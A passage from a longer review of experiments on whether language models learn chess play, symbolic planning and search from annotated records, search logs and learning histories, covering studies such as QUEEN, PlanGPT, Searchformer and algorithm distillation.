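These results don't show that explanations taught the model to play, because each model received the same kind of explanation during the test as in training. In one example, the explanation for the better move lists three moves and ends with "Checkmate!", while the other describes an exchange of pieces. A reader who knows that checkmate wins can answer without understanding the position. Models that Wang and colleagues had not trained on MATE also improved when given explanations. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, went from 56.4 per cent without explanations to 76.6 per cent with both kinds.

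The explanations also look more human-written than they are. Chess experts, including the former world champion Hou Yifan, wrote rules for choosing which strategic comment fits a position, and the wording comes from about twenty stock phrases for each of five themes. Stockfish supplied the lines of moves, so the most useful text in the table gives the model part of an engine's search.

Two further tests indicate how much the results depended on this help. When GPT-4o wrote the strategic comments instead, the trained model chose correctly 74.7 per cent of the time. With three candidates instead of two, the trained models scored 40 per cent without explanations and 55 to 57 per cent with them, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

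Training a model with explanations and testing it without them would show what it learns from them, but the MATE results don't include any such combination. The 63.5 per cent is the only figure for a trained model given just the board and the two moves, and that model's training included no explanations.

### Adding practice and reward

A developer can go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* with three general language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw a puzzle position with a list of legal moves, wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. In one version, the reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. In the other, Ruoss and colleagues' network supplied a graded reward, so a fairly good move received a higher reward than a blunder.

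Graded rewards generally worked better than the all-or-nothing reward, with which two of the three models learned nothing useful. But every model levelled off at or below 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved, compared with the 60 to 80 per cent that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts. They then trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 before applying the same rewards. These two models wrote fuller analyses but solved no more puzzles, and one solved fewer.

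Hwang and colleagues blamed a lack of chess in the models' original training data. Given a position and one to five legal moves, all the models scored 0 per cent at writing down the resulting position. When choosing between two moves from MATE, the best of them did little better than chance. Rewards have little to improve in a model that can't keep track of the board. If this explanation is right, practice mostly amplifies skill that a model has already learned from records.

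But they did not test this by varying the amount of chess in the original training. The notation may also explain part of the 0 per cent, because it is a dense string of letters and digits that language models read badly. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, avoided this problem by also giving their model a plain list of the pieces and their squares.

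The main change was to the explanations. Stockfish found the best line in each puzzle, and a general model, Gemini-3-Flash, then explained it as if working it out for the first time. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on about 40,000 of these explanations and then with reinforcement learning. Its test score rose from near zero to 40.9 per cent after the first stage and 48.1 per cent after the second. Gemini-3-Flash scored 40.8 per cent on its own. It's less surprising that the trained model did better, because the answers in the explanations came from Stockfish.

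The model got no explanations during the test, so this result, unlike MATE's, shows that a model can learn a skill from training on annotated records. It also fits Hwang and colleagues' view that their models lacked knowledge of chess, although Tang and colleagues changed the amount of text, its source and the presentation of the board together.

The model's skill at puzzles did not carry over to full games. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested Tang and colleagues' model in 32 full games against engines of various strengths, and it lost every one. In a separate test on positions from human games, more than 60 per cent of its moves were serious mistakes, meaning they cut the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. Most positions in a game don't have a winning move to find, as puzzles always do, and errors accumulate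 over a whole game.

### Look-ahead built into the training

Bhaskar and colleagues used that comparison to introduce QUEEN, a much stronger system published in October 2026. QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's rating of 2730.

QUEEN joins a small general language model to an existing chess network from the Leela Chess Zero family, which builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. The network plays at close to superhuman level without search. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the connections between the two, using questions such as which pieces can give check or where the pieces would stand after a given series of moves. They then taught the combined model a format for explaining moves, using 15,000 examples written by OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6-Sol.

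Each of the seven rounds then works as follows:

1. The current model examines a position and names three promising moves.
2. It writes an explanation of the position that follows each of them.
3. Another language model merges the three into one explanation of the original position, giving the best move and the drawbacks of the others.
4. The model trains on the merged explanations, so that next time it can produce something similar without examining the three positions separately.

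The training builds the explanation of a position from explanations of the positions one move later, as the Bellman equation does with numerical values. Each further round extends the look-ahead, because the explanations it merges were themselves built from explanations of later positions.

The procedure uses Stockfish to check moves at several points. If all three moves are serious mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them. If one of the explanations recommends a serious mistake in reply, the procedure moves to that position and starts again. It also drops a merged explanation if its predicted line becomes worse than the original where the two diverge.

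The gain of 915 points is not evidence that a model can recover planning from records, because the researchers wrote the theory into the training procedure, an engine checked the results, and an expert network supplied the understanding of the board. When they replaced the network with a written list of the pieces, the model's rating before the seven rounds fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating they give Tang and colleagues' model. Leaving out the preliminary questions had the same effect.

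The explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol were much less important. In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with stock sentences generated from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation function. That version began at 2115. After three rounds it had reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the original.

They also checked whether QUEEN simply repeats Leela's choices and adds a justification. In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN differed from Leela 54 per cent of the time. This is some evidence against simple repetition, though an inaccurate copy of Leela would also differ often in such positions.

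All the strong results with annotated chess records thus depend on an engine to provide the labels, generate the lines of play behind the commentary, or filter the data. The one experiment that relied on comments people wrote for other people produced a player that could beat random moves. That weak result may be due more to the small data set and the loss of the reasons given in the comments than to the worth of human commentary, which remains largely untested as a source of playing strength.

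### How well general language models play

A general model's training text includes chess games, comments and chess books, along with whatever it contains on decision theory. The model's playing strength shows what training on all of this text can achieve, but it can't be attributed to any one part.

For years the results were erratic. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, against programs on Lichess when it received the full list of moves so far. In *LLM Chess* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues gave more than 50 models no history but let them ask for the current board and the legal moves. Models not specially trained to reason won less than 1 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random, and most of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. Models with that training won 45 per cent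 on average. The best model tested against an engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758 on a scale based on chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results changed a good deal with the wording and format of the exchange, so a low score may partly reflect how the model receives the game.

Bhaskar and colleagues' ratings from October 2026 are much higher, but they are on the Lichess scale, so the difference can't be calculated by direct subtraction. All the general models in their comparison used a high reasoning setting.

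| Model | Rating from 32 games | Puzzles with no serious mistake on the first move | Use of chess concepts in explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 2.94 |
| Tang and colleagues' model | 514 (lost every game) | 43.2% | 2.16 |

With 32 games, the usual formula gives a margin of error of roughly 120 points either way, and more when the opponents are unevenly matched. The difference between Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol could be due to chance, but QUEEN's lead is too large for chance to explain.

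These general models reached ratings above 2000, the level of a strong club player, without a chess network attached. Because they write out their reasoning before each move, the ratings don't show how much of their strength comes from patterns learned in training and how much, if any, comes from comparing continuations in words during the game.

QUEEN plays far better than GPT-5.6-Sol (first column) but explains its moves less accurately (last column), sometimes describing threats or patterns that aren't on the board. GPT-5.6-Sol judged the explanations, and it may favour ones like its own. Bhaskar and colleagues still treat the weakness as real, because their training rounds improve QUEEN's choice of moves but can't teach it to name a pattern it has never seen described.

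## Experiments with logistics plans and other symbolic plans

Researchers in automated planning work with many small artificial worlds, called *domains*, each with its own objects and rules, whereas every game of chess follows the same rules. They describe every domain in the same notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a program called VAL checks proposed plans step by step. An experimenter can therefore train a model on plans from some domains and test it in a domain whose rules are new to it.

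### How to write down a planning problem

A planning problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must already be true, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. Suppose a truck is at a station, a parcel is at a warehouse, and a shop is waiting for the parcel. A cut-down version of the standard Logistics domain needs three actions:

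| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load(parcel, truck, place) | The truck and the parcel are both at the place | The parcel is in the truck | The parcel is at the place |
| drive(truck, from, to) | The truck is at the first place | The truck is at the second place | The truck is at the first place |
| unload(parcel, truck, place) | The truck is at the place and the parcel is in the truck | The parcel is at the place | The parcel is in the truck |

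A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment. If pre(a), add(a) and del(a) are the three right-hand columns for an action a, then a is possible when every fact in pre(a) belongs to s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

To apply an action, we cross out the facts it makes false and write in the ones it makes true. At the start, the truck can't load the parcel because they are in different places. Driving to the warehouse puts them in the same place, which satisfies the missing precondition. The whole plan is to drive to the warehouse, load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload it.

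This problem has only 12 states, since the truck can be in three places and the parcel can be in any of those or in the truck. With ten places and ten parcels, there are about 259 billion states. A shortest plan is a shortest route through the states, so the Bellman equation applies to it as it did to the delivery van, with each action adding 1 to the route's length.

Most of the experiments below accept any valid plan, however long, which can make large problems easy. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) mention in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* that delivering one package at a time solves Logistics problems of any size. A similar rule works in Blocksworld, a domain in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up never takes more than twice the minimum number of steps. A model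 that had learned either rule from its records would succeed on huge problems without comparing any alternatives, so success is weaker evidence of search than it looks, and failure is more informative.

An experimenter can also replace every name with a meaningless one and leave the structure alone:

| | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at(truck, station), at(parcel, warehouse) | fen(k7, d1), fen(r2, d4) |
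| Goal | at(parcel, shop) | fen(r2, d9) |
| First action of the plan | drive(truck, station, warehouse) | vash(k7, d1, d4) |
| Second action | load(parcel, truck, warehouse) | zol(r2, k7, d4) |
| Third action | drive(truck, warehouse, shop) | vash(k7, d4, d9) |
| Fourth action | unload(parcel, truck, shop) | trin(r2, k7, d9) |

A conventional planning program solves the original and renamed versions in the same way, because it uses only the preconditions and effects. A language model has been trained on many sentences about loading trucks and may rely on what the words mean, which the renamed version prevents.

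### Early models trained on plans

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made one of the first attempts to teach a language model to plan from examples. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on Blocksworld plans, but it still failed on most new problems.

Plansformer, from 2022, was a language model fine-tuned on a large number of plans from several domains. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) reports that roughly 75 to 90 per cent of Plansformer's plans were valid, depending on the domain.

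PlanGPT (2024) comes closer to the traces-only model of the ideal experiment, because its developers trained it from scratch on data with no English text. They trained a separate network for each domain on about 63,000 problems, with several plans for each problem from a conventional planner. The network receives the starting facts, the goal and the plan, but not the table of actions, so it has to learn from the plans alone that, for example, a truck must reach a parcel before loading it. The plans are bare traces, although the planner did search to produce them.

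The published scores were 99.5 per cent in Blocksworld and 94 per cent in Visitall, a domain where an agent must visit every cell of a grid. But Fritzsche and colleagues found that 1,931 of the 6,231 Visitall test problems were also in the training set, as were 2,418 of the 2,419 different starting positions in the test set. They didn't check the other domains for overlap.

The names in Visitall were a second problem. PlanGPT's developers had randomised object names in most domains, so that the network couldn't attach meaning to them, but each grid cell kept a name that gave its coordinates. Fritzsche and colleagues ran the published network again with random cell names, and its score fell from 93.8 per cent to zero. The problem still listed which cells were adjacent, so the renaming removed nothing that a planner would need. The network had apparently been reading the coordinates and ignoring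 the list. In Blocksworld, where names had never carried information, renaming changed the score only from 99.55 to 99.36 per cent. (They tried a single random renaming in each case.)

Abdelkader and colleagues tested the published networks on standard competition problems in seven domains, leaving out Visitall. PlanGPT solved 79 per cent of problems on average, while a conventional planner using fast, greedy search solved 88 per cent. PlanGPT did better in Floortile, a domain in which robots paint tiles, solving 97 per cent while greedy search solved 34 per cent. In Logistics, PlanGPT solved 43 per cent, while greedy search solved every problem.

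### Larger problems

Because of the overlap, and because PlanGPT's data included no set of larger problems, Fritzsche and colleagues built new data for four domains and retrained the network on it. In Logistics, the training problems had one, three or five delivery goals. One test used problems with the numbers in between, two and four, and another used problems with seven to fifteen goals. In Blocksworld, the training problems had four, six or seven blocks. One test used problems with five blocks, and the other used problems with nine to seventeen.

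PlanGPT generated plans in three ways. The simplest took the network's most probable next word each time. In the second, a program ruled out illegal actions as the network generated the plan. The third also updated the state after each action and restarted the network from the new state. With the best method for each domain, PlanGPT solved between 44 and 67 per cent of new problems within the training range, but at most 2 per cent of larger ones. In Logistics, it solved 44 per cent of the problems within the training range and none of the larger ones. Without a program blocking illegal actions, the 44 per cent fell to 7 per cent.

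PlanGPT's low scores within the training range may understate what it can do, because each network was retrained for only twelve hours, always with random names, and on only a dozen Logistics problems, although plans from every state in those problems were available. PlanGPT fails on larger problems for a more basic reason. It learns a separate adjustment for each position in the text, and a longer problem uses positions for which it has never learned one.

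Fritzsche and colleagues think the main difficulty is the number of ways to write the same problem. Eight names can be assigned to eight objects in 40,320 ways, and a network has to learn from examples that the choice of names makes no difference. They designed a network that ignores the order of the starting facts and trained it on pairs of problems that were identical except for their objects' names, with a penalty whenever it processed the two differently. It had 16 million parameters, compared with PlanGPT's 117 million. At its best, it solved 79, 64 and 13 per cent of the larger problems in three of the domains, but it too solved none in Logistics.

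So two networks that learned from the same small problems differed greatly in how well they generalized beyond them. A developer who filters data therefore can't tell from a test on one type of network how much planning skill a set of records would give another.

Problem size matters much less when a model writes a program instead of a plan. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) reports on Python programs that language models wrote to solve every problem in a domain. For each of 12 domains, GPT-4o wrote at least one program that solved every test problem, and manual inspection indicated that these programs would solve any problem the domain's generator can produce. A rule such as "deliver one package at a time" takes only a few lines of code, with a loop that repeats as often as necessary. But GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of code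 and theory, so the result shows only that a model can express a general rule more reliably than it can follow it over hundreds of steps.

### Aimless plans and efficient ones

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether it matters how purposeful the plans in a training corpus are. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an openly available language model with 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of plan. The first kind came from random walks, in which a program took up to five legal actions at random and the state it reached became the "goal". The second kind also came from random walks, but these could never return to an earlier state. The third kind, which they call optimal, came from a standard planner and was short and direct. Within each domain, every model got the same number of plans.

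The domains were Blocksworld with three to five blocks and a simplified Logistics with aeroplanes but no trucks. On new problems of familiar size, every model reached the goal 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so these problems alone showed little difference between the three kinds of record.

Emami and colleagues then stopped each model partway through a plan, listed every possible next action, and looked at the probability the model assigned to each. They reasoned that a model that had learned the rules should rank all the legal actions above all the illegal ones. They also gave the models Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks.

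| Training plans | Legal actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | Legal actions all ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached with 6 blocks | Goals reached with 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 6% |

The models' order in the ranking test is almost the reverse of their order on larger problems. The model trained on random walks was best at telling legal actions from illegal ones but never reached a goal in problems with six or more blocks. The model trained on optimal plans was worst at ranking but reached the most goals, 59 per cent, though that figure is an average over three training runs with widely different results.

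The ranking test accounts for part of this. A model that copies an efficient planner should give almost no probability to a legal but pointless action, such as driving an empty truck back and forth. Both that action and the illegal ones then have probabilities near zero, where their order means little. Emami and colleagues found signs that the models had learned more than their rankings suggest. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the networks' internal activity. The probes separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly for all three kinds of training, including on the larger problems.

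The probes were less successful at identifying the facts. They detected whether the hand was empty but often failed to identify which block was on which, and in Logistics they did worst on package locations. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models had only partly recovered the rules and states. Even when a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it to choose actions.

On problems with six to ten blocks, 51 to 72 per cent of the random-walk model's plans contained only legal actions. Its failure on these larger problems has at least two possible explanations. It may never have learned to work towards a distant goal, because its training records contained no distant goals. It had also trained only on very short plans, and a problem with ten blocks usually needs many more than five actions. Training on longer random walks would help to distinguish between these explanations.

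Most records of planning in ordinary text resemble the third kind more than the first. A delivery log, for example, describes trips that someone made for a reason. If these results carry over, a model trained on such logs would be better at working toward a goal than at identifying other actions it could have taken, and it would still perform worse on larger problems.

Gemma 2, the base model, was trained on large amounts of code, mathematics and general text before it was trained on any of the plans. The comparison between the three kinds of plan is still fair, since all the models started from Gemma 2, but the high scores on familiar problems don't show how much a model can learn from plans alone. A small network that Emami and colleagues trained from scratch on the same plans did poorly.

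### Recovering the rules from lists of actions

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, had much more success in learning the rules, using records better suited to the purpose. They also trained networks from scratch, so no earlier training could have helped.

The traces list actions but not the states between them. Some of the actions are impossible at the point where they appear, and the trace labels them as impossible. The learner can use these labels to infer facts about the missing states. Suppose a trace allows unload(parcel, truck, shop) after the truck has loaded the parcel and driven to the shop, but labels a second unloading straight afterwards as impossible. The learner can explain this by supposing a hidden fact that loading makes true and unloading makes false. This fact is that the parcel is in the truck, whatever the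 learner calls it.

Each trace also begins with markers for the facts that hold at the start and ends with tests of which facts hold at the finish. The networks learned to predict whether each action or test would succeed. Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted the rules in three steps:

1. They cut each training trace off after every action and asked the network which tests would succeed at that point, which gave them a full state for every moment.
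2. They made a fact a precondition of an action if it was true beforehand in at least 95 per cent of the cases where the action occurred.
3. They set the action's effect on each fact to the change that followed it most often.

The result is a table like the one for the truck, and an ordinary planning program can use it. In a Logistics domain with five cities and four packages, the planner used the extracted rules to solve all the test problems, including some whose starting facts and goals weren't in the training traces.

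The networks were less reliable than the rules extracted from them. Training traces had up to 50 actions and test traces up to 200, and a trace counted as correct only if the network classified every action in it correctly. Two networks of standard design got 28 and 41 per cent of the Logistics traces right. A third design, in which each position attends mainly to the most recent relevant action, got 98.7 per cent. For all three, the rules extracted from the short traces were accurate enough for perfect planning. The errors that build up when a network follows a long trace don't affect planning when a program applies the extracted rules instead.

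These traces differ from most records of planning in the wild. People seldom write down every impossible thing they tried, and Núñez-Molina and colleagues generated their actions at random, with possible and impossible ones equally likely. Each network also handled one fixed set of objects. (They could replace the names of particular blocks in an extracted rule with variables, which ought to make the rule apply to any number of blocks.)

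The network learned what each action does, and a conventional planner then chose all the actions. This division matters most for the filter, because the planner implements decision theory, which the company wanted to keep away from its model. The experiment shows that a network can learn all the rules of a small world from bare lists of actions with the failures marked. It gives no evidence that a network can also learn to search for a plan from those lists.

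### From one domain to another

A harder test of transfer is whether a model can plan in an unfamiliar domain when given its rules. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, an openly available language model with 1.7 billion parameters, in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026). They generated 40,000 problems with plans, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains, and trained the model on four-fifths of them. Unlike PlanGPT, this model received the full table of actions with every problem.

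The model produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new problems in the ten domains. Scores ranged from 100 per cent in Floortile and Spanner to 16 per cent in Satellite. In Transport, which resembles Logistics, it reached 84 per cent. Belcamino and colleagues then tested it on 250 problems from each of two new domains, Rover and Briefcase, and it solved none of them.

The model's plans for the new domains were mostly well formed, with relatively few precondition violations, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could evidently apply new rules correctly to the next step, so it had learned something about reading action tables in general. However, it had no way to tell which of the possible steps would help. Emami and colleagues' random-walk model failed on larger problems in a similar way.

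Belcamino and colleagues also tried training with rewards. They had a partly trained version of the model propose several plans for each training problem. A plan that reached the goal received a reward of 1, a legal plan that fell short received 0.1, and a plan with an impossible action received a penalty of 0.1. The score in the ten familiar domains rose from 51.9 per cent to about 80 per cent, but the score in the two new domains stayed at zero.

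They also varied how the problems looked. In one version, each training and test problem had its own set of meaningless names, and the overall score fell to 71.4 per cent. This renaming removes the ordinary meaning of the words and also prevents the model from learning what a symbol stands for across problems, so either effect could have caused the drop. In another version, they kept the names but removed step numbers and brackets from the plans. This doesn't change a plan's meaning, but the score fell to 72.2 per cent.

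Scores in individual domains changed much more than the overall scores. With meaningless names, Maintenance fell from 98 per cent to 0 and Blocksworld rose from 90 to 100. Without the step numbers, Blocksworld fell to 4. These individual changes are hard to interpret because every figure comes from one training run, and the unmodified model scored 96, 50 and 90 per cent on Blocksworld after one, two and three passes through the same data. The overall falls of more than ten points are better evidence that the model's skill depends on the surface of the text.

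Five hundred failures leave little doubt that the model did not transfer to Rover and Briefcase, but two domains are a small sample, and ten training domains are few to learn from. Belcamino and colleagues accept that a larger model, or training on many more domains, might transfer. A text corpus contains far more than ten kinds of planning problem, though its descriptions of the rules are much less careful.

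### General models on competition problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models trained on a large part of what people have written. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the action table, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write out the plan without using tools, and any valid plan counted.

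Every problem also had a version with random strings for all the names. Corrêa and colleagues later added newer models to the comparison.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
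| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the tracks of the 2023 competition, and here it had half an hour and one processor core for each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than it did with ordinary names and nearly as many with meaningless ones. (It used vastly more computing power. Conventional planners solve many such problems in seconds.)

The models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of error, only 13 per cent of 200-step plans would have no errors. Either these models make errors far less often, or they catch many of them while reasoning, before they write the final plan.

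Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where plans repeat a pattern. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30 and 23. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which one careless push can make the goal unreachable, Gemini solved 15 problems and the planner solved 22. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often started by putting every block on the table, so some of its success probably comes from knowing a good rule for the domain.

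The meaningless names were supposed to hide which domain a problem came from, but in its reasoning Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It never identified the other four domains. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognising the domain, renaming should have hurt it more in the domains it failed to recognise.

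One of the four unrecognised domains was Rovers, which appears to be the same as the Rover domain where Belcamino and colleagues' model solved nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 Rovers problems with ordinary names and 15 without. The two studies used problems of different difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently solve some Rovers problems from the action table without familiar words. These results make it hard to defend the claim that language models only ever match patterns of words in planning problems.

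Tests with meaningless names are much less useful for showing what a model can learn from records of planning. The names stop a model from relying on the everyday meaning of words, but they don't remove its knowledge of decision theory. A model trained on explanations of how to search through states can apply the method to actions called zol and vash as easily as to load and drive. General models were almost certainly trained on planning textbooks, papers about these same domains and the code of conventional planners. Their developers don't publish the training text, so outside researchers can't remove this material and retrain the models.

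Reinforcement learning is the other obstacle. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably does much better than GPT-4.1 because it was specially trained on problems that require reasoning. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on much the same books and papers, and it solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none without them. If they are right, reading both theory and records was not enough to produce this skill, and practice supplied much of what was missing. However, the two models may also differ in size, in data and in how much they write before answering.

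Belcamino and colleagues' model also got practice, but it still failed in new domains. It was much smaller than the general models and practised on only ten kinds of problem. To isolate the effect of the records, an experiment would train a large model on data without decision theory, give it the same varied practice as GPT-5, and compare it with an otherwise identical model whose training data included decision theory.

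## Experiments with records of search and of learning

Conventional planners found many of the plans in the previous experiments by searching, but the records left out the search. Some researchers have trained models on the search itself, and others on the full history of a program as it learned its task. These records contain much more of what decision theory describes.

### What a search log and a learning history add

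A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard search program for finding shortest routes. For each place it has found, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the cost still to come, and it explores the place with the lowest sum next. Suppose it estimates the delivery van's remaining cost from straight-line distance, which gives 5 at the depot, 4 at A and 3 at B. The whole search log is then:

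| Line of the log | What happens |
|---|---|
| create depot 0 5 | The search starts with a cost so far of 0 and an estimate of 5 |
| close depot 0 5 | A* explores the roads out of the depot |
| create A 2 4 | A costs 2 to reach, and the sum is 6 |
| create B 5 3 | B costs 5 to reach, and the sum is 8 |
| close A 2 4 | A has the lowest sum, so A* explores it first |
| create goal 11 0 | The route through A costs 11 |
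| close B 5 3 | B's sum of 8 is below 11, so A* explores B before settling |
| create goal 8 0 | The route through B costs 8, which replaces the 11 |
| close goal 8 0 | No other route can be cheaper, so the search ends |
| plan depot B goal | A* reads off the route |

A record of the finished plan has only the last line of the full log, so a model must learn to get from the road costs to the route without seeing any intermediate steps. In the full log, each line follows from the map and the earlier lines by a small step, such as an addition or a comparison. A model could in principle learn these steps and repeat them on a map of any size. Training on the full log can also reveal some faulty rules. For example, a learner that always takes the cheaper last road can predict the plan but not the lines with the costs.

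A learning history instead records how choices change in response to results. Suppose a new driver doesn't know the road costs. She goes through A on Monday at a total cost of 11, tries B on Tuesday at a total cost of 8, and uses B for the rest of the week. Her record contains no map or look-ahead. A model that can predict Wednesday's choice for many drivers on many maps must be comparing the earlier totals, and it could do the same when it has to find a route itself.

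### Training on A* runs

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned A* runs into training text in almost exactly this form, with grid coordinates in place of names. They trained networks from scratch to solve mazes. Some networks learned from each maze and its shortest path, and others also learned from the log of the search that found the path.

The networks trained on logs found a shortest path more often than larger networks trained only on plans, and they needed a tenth as many training examples. But the logs made each example ten to a hundred times longer, so these networks needed fewer solved mazes, though no less text.

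In one version, A* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had only one correct log. The networks reproduced the log and plan without a wrong token in more than 90 per cent of new mazes, even though the logs ran to thousands of tokens. If errors were independent, getting a 3,000-token log right that often would require an error rate below about one in 28,000 tokens. However, the new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so this result does not show transfer to unfamiliar kinds of maze.

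Lehnert and colleagues then went beyond imitation, using the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They first trained a network on logs from a version of A* that broke ties at random. The network then generated 32 logs and plans for each training puzzle. If the shortest log ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original, it replaced the original in the training data. They called the model they had after three rounds of this Searchformer.

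| Training | Parameters | Optimal plans on 200 new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 92.2% |
| Logs and plans | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Logs and plans, then three rounds on shorter logs (Searchformer) | 45 million | 93.7% |

Imitating A* therefore gained 4 points at the same network size. The later rounds gained another 2.9, which could easily be chance, because both figures have a standard error of 1.6 points. They had a clearer effect on the length of the search. The network trained by imitation alone wrote logs about as long as those of A*, while Searchformer's were on average 26.8 per cent shorter when it found an optimal plan.

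The shorter searches came from selection, not from the original records. Some A* runs are short because ties happen to break the right way, and keeping the shortest runs may have taught the network how to break them. Selection also required a program to check whether each plan was optimal, and a model that only reads text doesn't get that check.

### Logs that include failed searches

A* always finds a best route, but many real searches fail. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept the records of failed searches. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines all the given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

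*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but adding or subtracting the remaining 3 gives 13 or 7. It then goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Finally, it goes back again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, then reaches the target with 5 + 5 = 10. The log includes every dead end, while a record of the solution would contain only the last two sums.

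Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search strategies to produce 500,000 logs for problems with four numbers. Only 57 per cent of the logs reached the target. They trained one network with 250 million parameters on these logs and an identical network on 500,000 correct solutions without any search. The first network solved 51.3 per cent of new problems, and the second solved 25.7 per cent.

Some of this advantage comes from having more attempts, because a log counts as correct if the solution appears anywhere in it, whereas the other network gives only one answer. Giving that network many attempts per problem would make the comparison fairer. However, the network trained on logs had to do all its own arithmetic, and it made only about two arithmetic mistakes per log. Its accuracy was slightly below the average of the strategies it had copied.

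The next stage again added feedback, but most of the network's skill still came from imitation. In one version, the network wrote logs for its training problems and trained on the successful ones. After three rounds, the share of new problems it solved had risen by about 5 percentage points. In the other version, a reward for correct and short logs raised that share by about 6 points.

The improved networks also solved about 36 per cent of a sample of training problems for which the original log recorded a failed search. However, each problem had only one log, so a different strategy might have succeeded. The networks solved about 4 per cent of the problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve. This is a small improvement on the strategies they learned from, though a program that tried every combination would have solved all of these problems.

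Search logs can be hard to learn from. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) first trained a model directly on logs from a modified A* for arithmetic puzzles. The model made arithmetic errors, contradicted its own earlier steps and repeated operations, although its training loss looked stable. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage of random exploration that was valid but didn't have to reach any target. Random plans likewise taught Emami and colleagues' model which actions were legal.

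### Histories of programs that learn

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained networks on histories like the new driver's. Their method works as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning program practises many separate tasks, and the researchers save every observation, action and reward in order, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
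2. A network learns to predict each action from a stretch of the preceding history that is long enough to cover several attempts.
3. The researchers stop training and give the network a new task. Its parameters no longer change, but its input now includes the growing record of its own attempts.

One task was a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The network saw only its own position and received a reward of 1 when it reached the goal. After 20 moves it started again from the centre. As the attempts accumulated in its input, it learned to go to the goal. In a harder version it had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, whose positions could be combined in 6,561 ways. After training on fewer than 2,000 of these combinations, it came close to the best possible score on combinations that were mostly new to it.

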